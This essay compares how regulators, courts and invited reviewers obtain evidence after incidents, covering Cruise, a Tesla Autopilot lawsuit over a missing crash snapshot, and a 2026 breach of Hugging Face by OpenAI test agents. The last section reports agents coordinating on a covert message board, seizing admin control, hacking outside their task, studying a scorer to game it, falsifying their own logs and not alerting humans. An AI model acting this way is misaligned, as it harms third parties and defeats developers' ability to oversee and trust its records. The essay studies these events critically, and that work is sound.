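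A company that fails to report on time, fully or truthfully can face civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. Cruise's fine was about 1% of that maximum. A company may ask NHTSA to keep its description of a crash confidential as business information. If NHTSA agrees, reporters and injured people cannot compare that description with what they know.

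In May 2026, NHTSA announced in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that it would keep the order in its current form and planned to make it a permanent regulation. Otherwise, the order expires in April 2028. NHTSA declined to require reports of near misses because of the extra work for companies. It also sought to reinstate the order's clearance under a federal paperwork law, which was last approved in March 2023. Under that law, nobody has to answer a federal information request that lacks a valid clearance number, so any gap in clearance could give a reluctant company an argument for not reporting.

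Consumer Reports (2025) complained that the amended order did little about companies that under-report. NHTSA partly makes up for this with news coverage and complaints from vehicle owners. When it opened its investigation of Cruise, it listed four incidents involving pedestrians. It knew of two of them only from social media, and those two may not have met the criteria for a report.

### Whether to trust an investigation the company paid for

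Quinn Emanuel's report contains much that hurt its client, including the message about being backed into a corner and the notes calling the dragging the biggest issue. Cruise had strong reasons to disclose this material. It needed to satisfy the DMV to get its permits back. A CPUC judge had also ordered it to attach the report to a proposed settlement, so the CPUC would have received it within days even if Cruise had not published it. Prosecutors later gave Cruise credit for making the findings public and for sharing some privileged documents. Quinn Emanuel had marked the report as privileged, so a company without these pressures could have kept all of it confidential.

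Bryant Walker Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, notes that Quinn Emanuel's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not cover GM's, although GM was also the firm's client. GM clearly knew about the dragging by the time it pressed Cruise to correct the 30-day report, but Quinn Emanuel's report does not show when GM found out or what its executives said about the dragging.

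The firm did not interview the regulators, so on disputed points, such as what the DMV saw, it relied mainly on Cruise's witnesses and records. It also could not interview four contractors who were at the scene, some of whom refused after Cruise laid them off. Exponent, the engineering consultancy Cruise hired to explain the crash itself, worked from data Cruise supplied and said it could not guarantee that the data was complete.

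Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish that anyone had meant to mislead regulators, and blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and lack of coordination. Ten months later, Cruise admitted to a charge that includes intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation. The admission was part of a bargain and no court tested it, so it does not prove that the lawyers were wrong. They also argued, reasonably, that a company trying to hide the dragging from NHTSA would hardly have sent it the video before filing the report. But this argument counts more against an organised plan than against the possibility that individual employees may have noticed that officials had missed something and kept quiet.

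The report is therefore more reliable about who received which message, and when, than about why people acted as they did. An oversight body can test such a report by questioning someone who worked on it. The CPUC's judge ordered Cruise to bring a witness with personal knowledge of the report to a February 2024 hearing.

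## A lawsuit that recovered missing Tesla crash data

Cruise had a full video of its accident and eventually gave it to every regulator that asked. In Benavides v. Tesla, tried in federal court in Miami in 2025, Tesla told the plaintiffs it did not have the recording they wanted.

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S along a two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged. The system limits the car to 45 miles per hour on such roads, but McGee had pressed the accelerator and was doing 62. He dropped his phone and bent down to get it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the couple standing next to it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

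Benavides Leon's sister sued Tesla in April 2021, and Angulo sued in 2022. They argued that Autopilot was defective and that Tesla had not warned drivers properly. To prove it, they needed to know what the car's software had detected in the last few seconds before the crash.

When a Tesla crashes, its computer packs this information into a file called a snapshot and sends it to the company. Tesla can use the snapshot to make an augmented video showing what the car's systems detected and planned to do.

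### Requests, hearings and a dead end

Discovery begins with written requests for documents and data. The other side must comply with each request or object to it, for example because the request is too broad or covers privileged messages.

The plaintiffs asked for the crash data and the augmented video in May 2023, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025). Tesla searched its servers and found front-camera footage and some diagnostic logs, but no snapshot. Tesla therefore concluded that the car had never sent one and that the company could not make the video.

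The plaintiffs took the dispute to a magistrate judge, who handles such matters before trial, and in March 2024 he told Tesla to produce any further logs and videos that existed. The two sides could not agree on how to put his instruction in writing, so they returned to him in May, when Tesla said it had already handed over everything it had. The plaintiffs had no evidence that another search would find more, and their lawyers began preparing for a trial without the snapshot.

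### The copy in the car

The Florida Highway Patrol still had two of the car's computers, including the one that ran Autopilot. About two months after the crash, its lead investigator, Corporal David Riso, had taken them to a Tesla service centre for a meeting that one of Tesla's lawyers had arranged. According to Thadani and Siddiqui in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, a technician copied some files to a thumb drive and told Riso that the data was corrupted. The technician later testified that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that the computer had transmitted data during the visit.

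In August 2024, the plaintiffs got both computers from the Highway Patrol. Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held. The plaintiffs' consultant, a hacker known online as greentheonly who had spent years extracting data from damaged Teslas, objected that this could destroy the evidence. The plaintiffs' forensic engineer also testified that switching it on could trigger software updates.

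The two sides eventually agreed on terms, and that October the hacker examined an exact copy of the computer's memory. Within minutes he found the snapshot data, marked for deletion but still readable. He also confirmed that Tesla's servers had received the snapshot moments after the crash. Tesla inspected the same computers and recovered more logs but no snapshot. It later admitted that the file had been on its servers all along.

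Formal discovery had not produced the file. The plaintiffs found it because there was a second copy that Tesla did not control. An AI agent usually runs on computers that belong to its developer or a cloud provider, so an injured person is unlikely to have the hardware that holds the logs. Even for cars, recovering data this way may be getting harder. The hacker told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla had tightened access to its data and that he could not extract such a snapshot from a car that crashed today.

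### What the data showed

By the time of trial, Tesla did not dispute that the car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the parked Tahoe. The car gave McGee no audible warning and did not use its emergency brakes, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). About 1.65 seconds before the impact, Autopilot shut itself off and displayed a visual alert.

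The augmented video played to the jury showed the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away. At 62 miles per hour, those distances take about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds to cover. The plaintiffs also said the car's logs showed its radar picking up the Tahoe from more than 350 feet, or nearly four seconds, away.

Tesla's lawyer said the video proved that McGee could have reacted if he had been watching the road. McGee accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet, about 11 seconds away at that speed. The plaintiffs said the video showed that the system had detected the danger and failed to warn the driver.

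The case also revealed that Autopilot had locked McGee out 23 times for inattention in the three months he had owned the car. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and carried on. Tesla's systems recorded this, but the company did not significantly restrict his use of Autopilot. Tesla instructed drivers in the owner's manual to use automatic steering only on highways and limited-access roads, yet the software let McGee use it on the road where he crashed.

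### Tesla's account of the missing file

Tesla said it had made an honest mistake. When a snapshot arrives, Tesla's system unpacks the files and spreads them across several servers. Staff normally find them by searching for the ID of the trip or of the car's Autopilot computer. Tesla said it found nothing with either search and had no reason to try the hacker's "unconventional and untested" recovery methods. Its lawyer, Joel Smith, called the company "clumsy" and told the jury it would "never think about hiding" data that helped its defence.

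The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had indexed the file correctly and that someone had later tried to delete it. According to Thadani and Siddiqui, a software engineer and manager on the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in its central database.

The plaintiffs asked the judge, Beth Bloom, to punish Tesla by ruling in their favour without a trial, or by treating it as proven that Autopilot was defective. A US federal court can do either when a party disobeys a discovery order. Courts generally reserve the harshest penalties for cases where the party acted in bad faith, the other side's case was harmed and no milder penalty would be adequate. In April 2025, Bloom found too little evidence that Tesla had meant to hide or destroy the data, and described its failure as negligent. She ordered Tesla to repay what the plaintiffs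 had spent on getting and testing the snapshot, which Tesla had already offered to do.

The judge's finding deserves more weight than either side's account, because she had read the testimony and had no stake in the result. It leaves some doubt, since she ruled only that the plaintiffs had not proved intent. Tesla's argument that the video helped its defence doesn't settle the question of intent either, because the plaintiffs thought the same video helped them.

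The ruling also shows how little a company may risk by searching badly. Bloom found that the plaintiffs' case had suffered no real harm because they had recovered the file in time to use it, and this counted against a severe penalty. A company that overlooks a file may therefore owe only the other side's costs if it is found out, and nothing if it is not. Courts are also lenient when a party carelessly loses electronic records. Under the rule quoted in *Mkrtchyan v. Sacramento County et al*, jurors may presume that the lost material was unfavorable to that party only if it meant to deprive its opponent of the material.

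The data dispute may have led the jury to impose a larger penalty. Someone familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that it probably had a "significant impact on the verdict". Two crash specialists discussed the missing data in Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025), but they focused on Tesla's weak monitoring of drivers and its failure to keep Autopilot off unsuitable roads. They did not suggest that the missing data had inflamed the jury.

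### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Tesla has to pay more than $42 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to the Marquette University Law School Faculty Blog (2025). McGee had settled separately.

Tesla (2025) asked Bloom to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, arguing in part that she should not have let the jury hear evidence about the data dispute. It also argued that Florida law caps punitive damages at three times the compensation, which would reduce them to about $127 million. In February 2026 she upheld the verdict, saying the trial evidence "more than supported" it (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026).

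Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In November 2026 it was still asking the court to throw out the verdict, arguing that McGee's recklessness had caused the crash and that the car had no defect (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

### Why the plaintiffs found what the police had missed

The Highway Patrol had the Autopilot computer for five years without recovering the snapshot. It needed the snapshot less than the plaintiffs did, because McGee had told officers at the scene that he had looked down and run the stop sign. Riso also relied on Tesla's technician to read the data. The plaintiffs could win damages only by proving that Tesla shared the blame, so they had a strong reason to keep looking after Tesla said there was nothing to find. The students with weak cases in the 1973 experiment had a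 similar incentive.

The plaintiffs also knew that this kind of file existed, because Tesla was producing augmented videos in two California lawsuits. Someone injured by an AI agent will seldom have such a lead.

### What NHTSA got by asking Tesla

NHTSA can ask about every car a company has sold and can force a recall, while a lawsuit is usually about one crash. In December 2023, after a long NHTSA investigation, Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen Autopilot's warnings to drivers.

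In August 2025, the same month as the verdict, NHTSA opened an inquiry into why Tesla had filed many of the crash reports required under the Standing General Order months late. According to NHTSA (2025), Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection and said it had fixed the problem. Tesla had given a similar explanation in Miami, where its systems had also failed to find existing data.

In September, NHTSA sent Tesla a request covering about 120 reports. It asked when Tesla first learned of each crash, what each employee involved did, and which system outages delayed the reports. Tesla also had to list any document it withheld as privileged, with the names of the sender and recipients. An agency can use this list, called a privilege log, to challenge doubtful claims of privilege.

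NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) also asked for a list of reportable crashes that Tesla knew about from customers' claims but had never reported. When NHTSA reissued the request two weeks later, it moved the deadline from 6 to 21 November and replaced that question with one about how Tesla handles complaints and lawsuits that its own data does not confirm. Tesla could answer the new question without admitting that it had failed to report any crash. NHTSA also added a question about why Tesla had not reported one particular crash, which the agency had read about in a newspaper.

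The inquiry was still open in late April 2026, according to Money Talks News' *Tesla Model Y Probe Ends. What It Means for Buyers, Stock Prices* (2026). The inquiry's weakness is that NHTSA asked Tesla to explain its own outages, whereas the plaintiffs in the lawsuit could test a similar explanation against the car's computer.

NHTSA also has to wait while the company searches. In December 2025, it asked Tesla about Full Self-Driving, the company's more advanced driver-assistance system, after complaints about cars running red lights and driving on the wrong side of the road. Tesla said it had 8,313 records left to check by hand, at about 300 a day, and that three large requests in short succession were "unduly burdensome", according to Asianet Newsable's *Tesla Buys Time On FSD Probe* (2026). NHTSA gave it five more weeks, far less than the 17 months between the plaintiffs' first request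 and the discovery of the snapshot.

The agency can also demand sworn answers. In September 2026, it ordered Tesla to show under oath that its Cybercab, a car without a steering wheel, met federal safety standards (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*). An oath makes lying riskier, but it does not help when a company sincerely believes a file doesn't exist.

### When lawsuits find nothing or keep it secret

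By August 2025, Tesla had won two trials over alleged design flaws in its technology and settled at least four other cases before trial. In the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking, and the jury found that Tesla was not to blame, according to the Marquette University Law School Faculty Blog's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. Discovery may still have found evidence in these cases, but the results show that evidence from inside a company may not outweigh a driver's own mistakes.

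A settlement can keep evidence from becoming public. The family of Walter Huang, who died in the Mountain View crash, settled with Tesla on confidential terms in April 2024, just before trial. The public knows a good deal about that crash because the NTSB, which removed Tesla as a party to its investigation, published its findings. Without a public investigation, a confidential settlement may leave outsiders with little more than the complaint.

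The Miami case could also have ended in a settlement, and the story of the snapshot might then never have come out. Angulo and Neima Benavides told Thadani and Siddiqui that they had turned down "a lot of money" and a confidential settlement because they wanted the public to know what had happened. Tesla had also rejected a $60 million settlement proposal, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026).

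While a case is going on, a judge can issue a protective order, which limits who may see evidence and what they may do with it. Companies ask for these orders to protect trade secrets and customers' data, and opponents often agree because they get documents faster that way. Outsiders, such as the next injured person or a regulator, may then have to request the same records from the beginning. Bloom's ruling on the missing snapshot was headed "sealed", although it is now public. This secrecy makes it hard to measure whether lawsuits find more than regulators do, because the best-known examples come from the few cases that reach a public trial.

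Discovery also requires an injured person with a claim large enough to interest a lawyer, so a near miss by an AI agent may produce no lawsuit. The Miami verdict came more than six years after the crash, and an AI developer might replace its model several times in that period.

Courts can be slow to obtain evidence when there is no second copy to find, as another Florida case shows. flyingpenguin's *Liar, Liar, Underbody on Fire* reports that a family sued in October 2021 over the death of their 19-year-old daughter in a Tesla. In November 2023, the court ordered Tesla to hand over testing documents. Tesla produced about 5,200 pages in March 2025, but they included none of the test reports the family wanted. On 25 July, four days before a hearing, it produced 123,000 pages that included the reports (CleanTechnica, 2025).

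In this case, the judge found that Tesla had wilfully disregarded his orders. He called its claim that it had not located the reports "not credible", and a Tesla witness testified that staff could find them by clicking on links, according to Electrek. Law360's *Tesla Faces Case-Ending Sanctions In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit* reports that the family has since asked the court for sanctions that would end the case.

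## The Hugging Face breach: invited reviewers and subpoenas

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Within four weeks of linking the agents to the breach, OpenAI let outside researchers read more than a thousand of the agents' transcripts, though no court or regulator had ordered it to. By contrast, the Miami plaintiffs had needed 17 months to get one file that Tesla said it did not have. Meanwhile, state attorneys general began using their compulsory powers over the Hugging Face breach.

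### How the story came out

Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to find out whether the intruder had reached any OpenAI data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's security staff to odd activity in one of their own tests. A day later they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had come across the name of one of OpenAI's servers. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July that its own agents were probably involved, and told the public on 21 July.

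By then OpenAI had little to gain from staying silent, because one of the victim's own logs pointed to OpenAI. Services Australia had no such clue about the Medicare breach.

| Date in 2026 | Who | What became public |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | It had suffered an intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI | Its own models were involved |
| 5 August | OpenAI, at the Black Hat security conference | Agents had been leaving each other messages on an internal server since May, and had also broken into OpenAI's own network |
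| 26 August | OpenAI, in a 37-page report | Staff had seen warning signs in May, June and early July |
| 26 August | METR and Redwood Research, in a 91-page report | About 700 agents took part in the attack, and some had falsified records of their own actions |

Before the reports of 26 August, outsiders believed one or two agents had carried out the attack, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

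The warning signs are the most damaging part of OpenAI's account. On 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and agents reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a hacking test in which agents were using the board, and the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the server that hosted the board. OpenAI fixed the weakness it had found and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, a day before the agents got out again. It said its incident response leaders had not grasped what the messages meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) took its headline from this part of the report.

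OpenAI published these facts five weeks after its first notice. It had promised a technical report by then, so it may have meant to disclose them all along. But 15 states had told it to keep its records, and Alabama had demanded the names of staff who had raised concerns, so OpenAI had reason to expect the warnings to come out anyway.

### What OpenAI let the reviewers see

METR, a non-profit research group that measures what AI models can do, called for independent investigations of incidents like this one shortly before its own review at OpenAI. It wanted investigators to establish which models had acted and which safeguards were on, and to trace the behaviour to particular training runs. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR acknowledged this could take weeks or months. On 29 July, METR and Redwood Research, which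 studies how to keep AI systems under control, agreed a much narrower review with OpenAI and started that evening.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out the terms in detail. The three reviewers spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They worked mainly from a copy of the agents' main message board, whose 1.2 million entries made up more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and raw written reasoning. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

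The reviewers could ask OpenAI for more data but could not search its systems themselves. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the unreleased research model behind about 95% of the agents, so the reviewers could not run it to recreate the events.

OpenAI chose the period under review, 26 June to 13 July, to run from when an agent first got administrator control of the server to the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. The two sides agreed on seven questions, most of them about what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid anything. OpenAI added one on whether the design of the test had contributed. The scope left out how training had produced the behaviour, whether similar incidents had happened, how well the safeguards worked and how OpenAI had handled its own investigation. It also left out the May warning, which came before the period, and the decision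 not to stop the test on 27 June, which none of the questions covered.

METR took no fee, in line with its usual policy, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000.

OpenAI could strike out any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the review. The reviewers' private report quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the published version to 30, on intellectual-property grounds, so the reviewers paraphrased others. It also removed some figures and some details of how it had trained the research model. In return, the reviewers could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had made any important cuts that the report did not disclose, and they said it had not.

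OpenAI sent comments or redactions four times, and its comments led the reviewers to correct errors and to change the structure, emphasis and tone. Wijk and colleagues admit that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting reviewers in future, and that this affected some judgement calls during editing. They stand by their conclusions.

A commenter on *Brief independent investigation* on the forum LessWrong blamed OpenAI for these terms. The commenter wanted a neutral party to have access like the National Transportation Safety Board's, required by law after serious incidents if developers would not offer it.

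### How the reviewers got the missing transcripts

Most of the review's value came from records that OpenAI did not provide at first. On the first visit, it supplied about 80 transcripts that its staff had selected, then another 200 on request. It had found them by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face. It handed over the full copy of the message board late on the last day.

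On 3 August the reviewers proposed a broader set of data. They offered to proceed without it if they could describe the gap, and OpenAI chose that option, saying the full set would take much longer to assemble.

During the second visit, the reviewers tested how much was missing from the transcripts. They picked 100 messages from the board at random, found 15 about the Hugging Face attack, and could trace only three of those to the agents that wrote them. Their next draft reported this and warned that the transcripts held a minority of the relevant activity, so the reviewers might have missed important events. OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 messages, estimated the share at roughly 30%, and invited the reviewers back to see a fuller set of transcripts.

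The third set came from a search for any transcript that mentioned the message board, so the selection didn't depend on anyone's judgement about what was interesting. This time the reviewers could tie 99 of 100 random messages to an agent whose transcript they had.

The reviewers had no power to demand anything, but they had a statistical test of completeness, and OpenAI knew the result would appear in a public report. This gave them the same kind of leverage as an auditor who threatens to qualify an opinion. Such leverage works only on a company that wants a clean report, and it was probably strong here because OpenAI had already advertised the review.

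The extra data changed the findings. On the third visit, the reviewers learned that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts. The reviewers' first search for deception had missed this. If the review had ended after the planned two days, the public would not have heard about it from the reviewers.

### What the two reports disagree about

Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, while OpenAI's narrative of the attack gives no number of agents. They found that over 90% of the agents already active on the board when the attack began soon joined in. One agent gave others hundreds of assignments. Many agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task, but none tried to alert a human. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six in which an agent considered doing so.

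The reports also differ on the agents' motives. OpenAI wrote that the agents were looking for the answers to their test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The evidence is suggestive but not strong. In a sample of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, an AI classifier found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60, but the reviewers did not have time to check its work closely.

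The accounts conflict more sharply over the logs. OpenAI reported that no attempt it observed to manipulate the record of an agent's actions had affected the logs its graders or monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. In one, the recorded command should have printed "REAL", but the output was "SPOOFTEST" because a hidden process had replaced the command. All the cases they found were small, obvious experiments, and the preparations were visible earlier in the same transcript. OpenAI may have meant that no tampering misled a grader, but its statement as worded is hard to reconcile with transcripts it supplied itself.

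The reviewers report that OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the server on 6 July, which OpenAI said erased everything on the agents' old message board. OpenAI wrote in its own report that it had taken the compromised server offline on 5 July and "preserved its storage". Both statements can be true if the old disk still exists, in which case the agents' June messages may exist too. The reviewers saw none of those messages apart from a single transcript that they had asked for.

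OpenAI's report covers matters that the reviewers could not. It describes how the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories, and how training had rewarded agents for cheating and for probing their surroundings. It also claims that the safeguards in OpenAI's public products would have flagged the attack. METR and Redwood did not check any of this or see the report before it was published. The commentary *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticized the report for quoting almost none of the models' reasoning and none from OpenAI's employees. The reviewers quoted some of the models' reasoning, but neither report explains what the on-call staff were thinking on 27 June.

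### When the evidence comes from the suspect

The agents were researching how to edit the records of their own activity, and by 19 July, a day before OpenAI copied the message board, they had administrator control over the machines that stored it. The reviewers found agents trying to delete messages but none succeeding. They think it unlikely that anything important is missing, but they can't rule it out. Many transcripts also have gaps because the agents' virtual machines sometimes reset and wiped the latest activity.

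Most transcripts also ran to millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so the reviewers delegated nearly all the reading to AI agents, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also powered about 5% of the attackers.

Sol made mistakes that took the reviewers some time to notice, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the reviewers asked another copy of Sol to check, it suggested that the first had made the episode sound too worrying. The reviewers found no sign that Sol had lied to them, but they doubt they would have noticed if it had.

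A regulator with the same transcripts would also have to choose between reading a small sample by hand and trusting a model, but it could at least use a model from a different developer. Wijk and colleagues also needed OpenAI to raise their usage limit tenfold and switch off the filters that had blocked Sol from analysing hacking.

### The states' warning not to delete anything

The compulsory route began on 3 August with a letter that obtained no evidence. The Iowa Attorney General announced in *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) that 15 states were demanding an explanation. The state attorneys general (2026) wrote that OpenAI might have broken state and federal law, including consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes, and asked it to immediately preserve all potentially relevant material.

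According to Forkast, the request covered unreleased models, safety policies and testing procedures, and the attorneys general warned that failing to keep records could bring sanctions. Stan (2026) reported in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* that the attorneys general also wanted any notes an agent had left for future versions of itself on how to escape OpenAI's controls.

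The letter arrived two weeks after OpenAI had identified its agents as the likely intruders. By then, the company had wiped and reinstalled the compromised machines it knew about and started rebuilding the affected cluster, along with its database and storage. It had to do this to get the agents out. OpenAI says it preserved some material, such as the files the agents had stored outside the company, but its account of the response does not mention copying the machines before wiping them.

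A preservation notice can still expose a company to a harsher penalty if it later deletes evidence. In the Miami case, the judge treated Tesla's failure over the missing file as negligence and ordered it to pay the other side's costs. A company that loses a file after 15 attorneys general have asked for it in writing will find it much harder to argue that it was merely careless.

### Alabama asks for names

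Alabama moved from asking to ordering within three weeks. It issued its subpoena on 20 August and announced it on 24 August, with answers due at 10:00 on 14 September. In the announcement, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) linked the subpoena to the coalition's letter. It has 16 requests, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI who raised a safety concern*. They include:

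- all documents related to the Hugging Face breach, and details of the testing that led to it
- details of every employee involved in training the model
- the safety measures OpenAI used during training
- the name of every employee who has ever raised a safety concern about any model test, with no limit on dates.

Gizmodo's *OpenAI has to answer to Alabama on Hugging Face hack* (2026) describes the last request more narrowly, as covering concerns about the training before the incident.

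The Alabama Attorney General used broad definitions in the subpoena to request evidence that the office could not yet describe. They define the breach by reference to OpenAI's public statements, beginning with its blog post of 21 July, and add any events "relating to" the ones described there. The definition of OpenAI includes its foundation, subsidiaries, board members and staff. Alabama drafted the subpoena six days before the two reports appeared, so it could not name the alert of 27 June or the preserved disk. The broad wording probably covers both, but OpenAI's lawyers will be the first to judge whether it does.

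A list of employees who raised concerns would give Alabama witnesses, which investigators often struggle to find. Boeing took about two months to give the accident board the names of 25 people on its door team. At OpenAI, the list might include members of the team that saw the message board in May, if they reported it as a safety problem. But OpenAI has to compile the list, so managers would learn whom the state may call, and an engineer who saw that happen might keep quiet about the next problem. The accident board's chair had the same worry about Boeing's workers. Alabama could instead have asked for the concerns first, and for names only once it knew whom it wanted to question.

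Alabama's legal basis may also be disputed. The state relied on a single section of its law against deceptive trade practices, which deals with misleading consumers, and cited no data-breach, privacy or federal statute. OpenAI could argue that a test of an unreleased model did not deceive anyone in Alabama. The state could answer that OpenAI has made public promises about safety. Such a dispute would take time, even if Alabama won.

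### California and the federal inquiries

California opened a formal investigation of the breach in September and served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI on 1 October. The next day, the California Department of Justice described the subpoena as part of a wider inquiry into hacking incidents at OpenAI and the dangers its models pose. That description is broad enough to cover other break-ins that the reviewers' terms excluded, such as the one at Medicare. Attorney General Rob Bonta said his office was asking "additional questions", but the department did not list its questions or give a deadline. It also invited anyone with information about similar incidents to come forward.

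California is also better placed than Alabama to enforce a subpoena, because OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco. If OpenAI refused to comply with a subpoena from Alabama, Alabama might need help from a California court.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, has opened an inquiry into several AI developers, including OpenAI, and Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri has opened one into the breach. The commission can compel documents and written answers, which it normally keeps confidential. A Senate committee can publish what it receives, so it may make more evidence public than the commission does, even if it obtains less.

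Little is known about what OpenAI has handed over. Alabama announced its subpoena three weeks before the answers were due. California made its announcement two and a half weeks after that deadline and does not describe a reply to either state. Attorneys general usually keep such material to themselves until they sue or settle.

### What OpenAI had to report without being asked

California's SB 53 was already in force in July. If OpenAI discovered the breach on 20 July, the act's 15-day deadline for an incident report would have fallen on 4 August.

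It is harder to say whether the breach counts. Nobody died or was injured, which rules out the triggers for stolen models and loss of control. The closest fit is the trigger for a model that uses deception to get past its developer's controls. The exception for tests of deception probably does not apply, because OpenAI designed this test to measure hacking. The disagreements between the two reports therefore have legal consequences. The trigger probably does not apply if the agents were only looking up answers and never altered a log that mattered, but there is a reasonable case that it does if they were studying the scorer to fool it and had learned to fake their own records. The developer would still have to make that judgement first, and it could decide either way, because it must also judge whether the deception materially increased catastrophic risk.

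The public may never learn what OpenAI decided, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public-records law. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer. Large developers must also regularly send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal model use. Those summaries could matter for a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, since investigators could use a subpoena to compare them with what staff had seen in May and June.

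SB 53 also gives the state a way to hear from employees without asking their employer for a list. A developer may not punish staff who assess or manage serious safety risks for telling the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for such reports and give each person who uses it a monthly update on the response. But the act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An engineer's concern in June about agents leaving notes on a package server might not have met that standard, although California's general whistleblower law protects reports of suspected law-breaking.

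New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it did not apply to this breach. It shortens the deadline to 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred. For a determination on 20 July, the report would have been due by 23 July. The act shares California's definition of an incident, so the same doubt would arise. The shorter deadline may give a developer a reason to delay its determination. OpenAI's responders knew on 5 July that agents had taken over an internal server, but did not reach a conclusion about Hugging Face until 20 July.

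### Comparing the two routes

| | Invited review | State subpoenas |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, counted from 20 July | On site after 9 days, public report after 37 | Alabama's answers due after 56 days, California's subpoena served after 73 |
| Technical depth | Raw reasoning from about 1,300 transcripts, with OpenAI's researchers on hand to explain it | Depends on the experts an attorney general can hire |
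| Choice of evidence | OpenAI set the dates and had the final say on data | The state sets the categories, and OpenAI's staff run the search |
| Publicity | Public report with OpenAI's redactions | Public demands, usually confidential answers |
| Legal privilege | OpenAI could withhold anything, privileged or not | OpenAI can withhold confidential communications with its lawyers |

The reviewers were faster mainly because OpenAI wanted them there, but also because they were specialists who knew what to ask for. An attorney general who received 1.2 million encoded message-board entries in September would need similar specialists, and there are few who don't already work with the big developers. The European Commission, which has sent OpenAI its own requests about the breach, faces the same shortage.

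The states have the advantage on matters that OpenAI kept out of the review, because they can subpoena the messages between the on-call staff on 27 June, whatever those staff told their managers, and the records of who decided to restart the tests. None of this is in the agents' transcripts. An attorney general can also question those people under oath, whereas the nine researchers who spoke to METR could say as much or as little as they liked.

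Privilege may prevent the states from obtaining one important account of the incident, the findings of the security firm CrowdStrike. In a 29 July update to its first notice, OpenAI (2026) named CrowdStrike as one of the advisers checking its understanding of the incident. Its August report described the firm as an expert "retained to assist counsel". That wording would support a claim of privilege, but such claims do not always succeed. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach, because the bank would have commissioned a similar report even without the threat of lawsuits. OpenAI also had operational reasons to want CrowdStrike's findings, and it used them publicly to support its own account. METR and Redwood did not work for OpenAI's lawyers, as far as their published terms show, so their papers would be harder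 to withhold.

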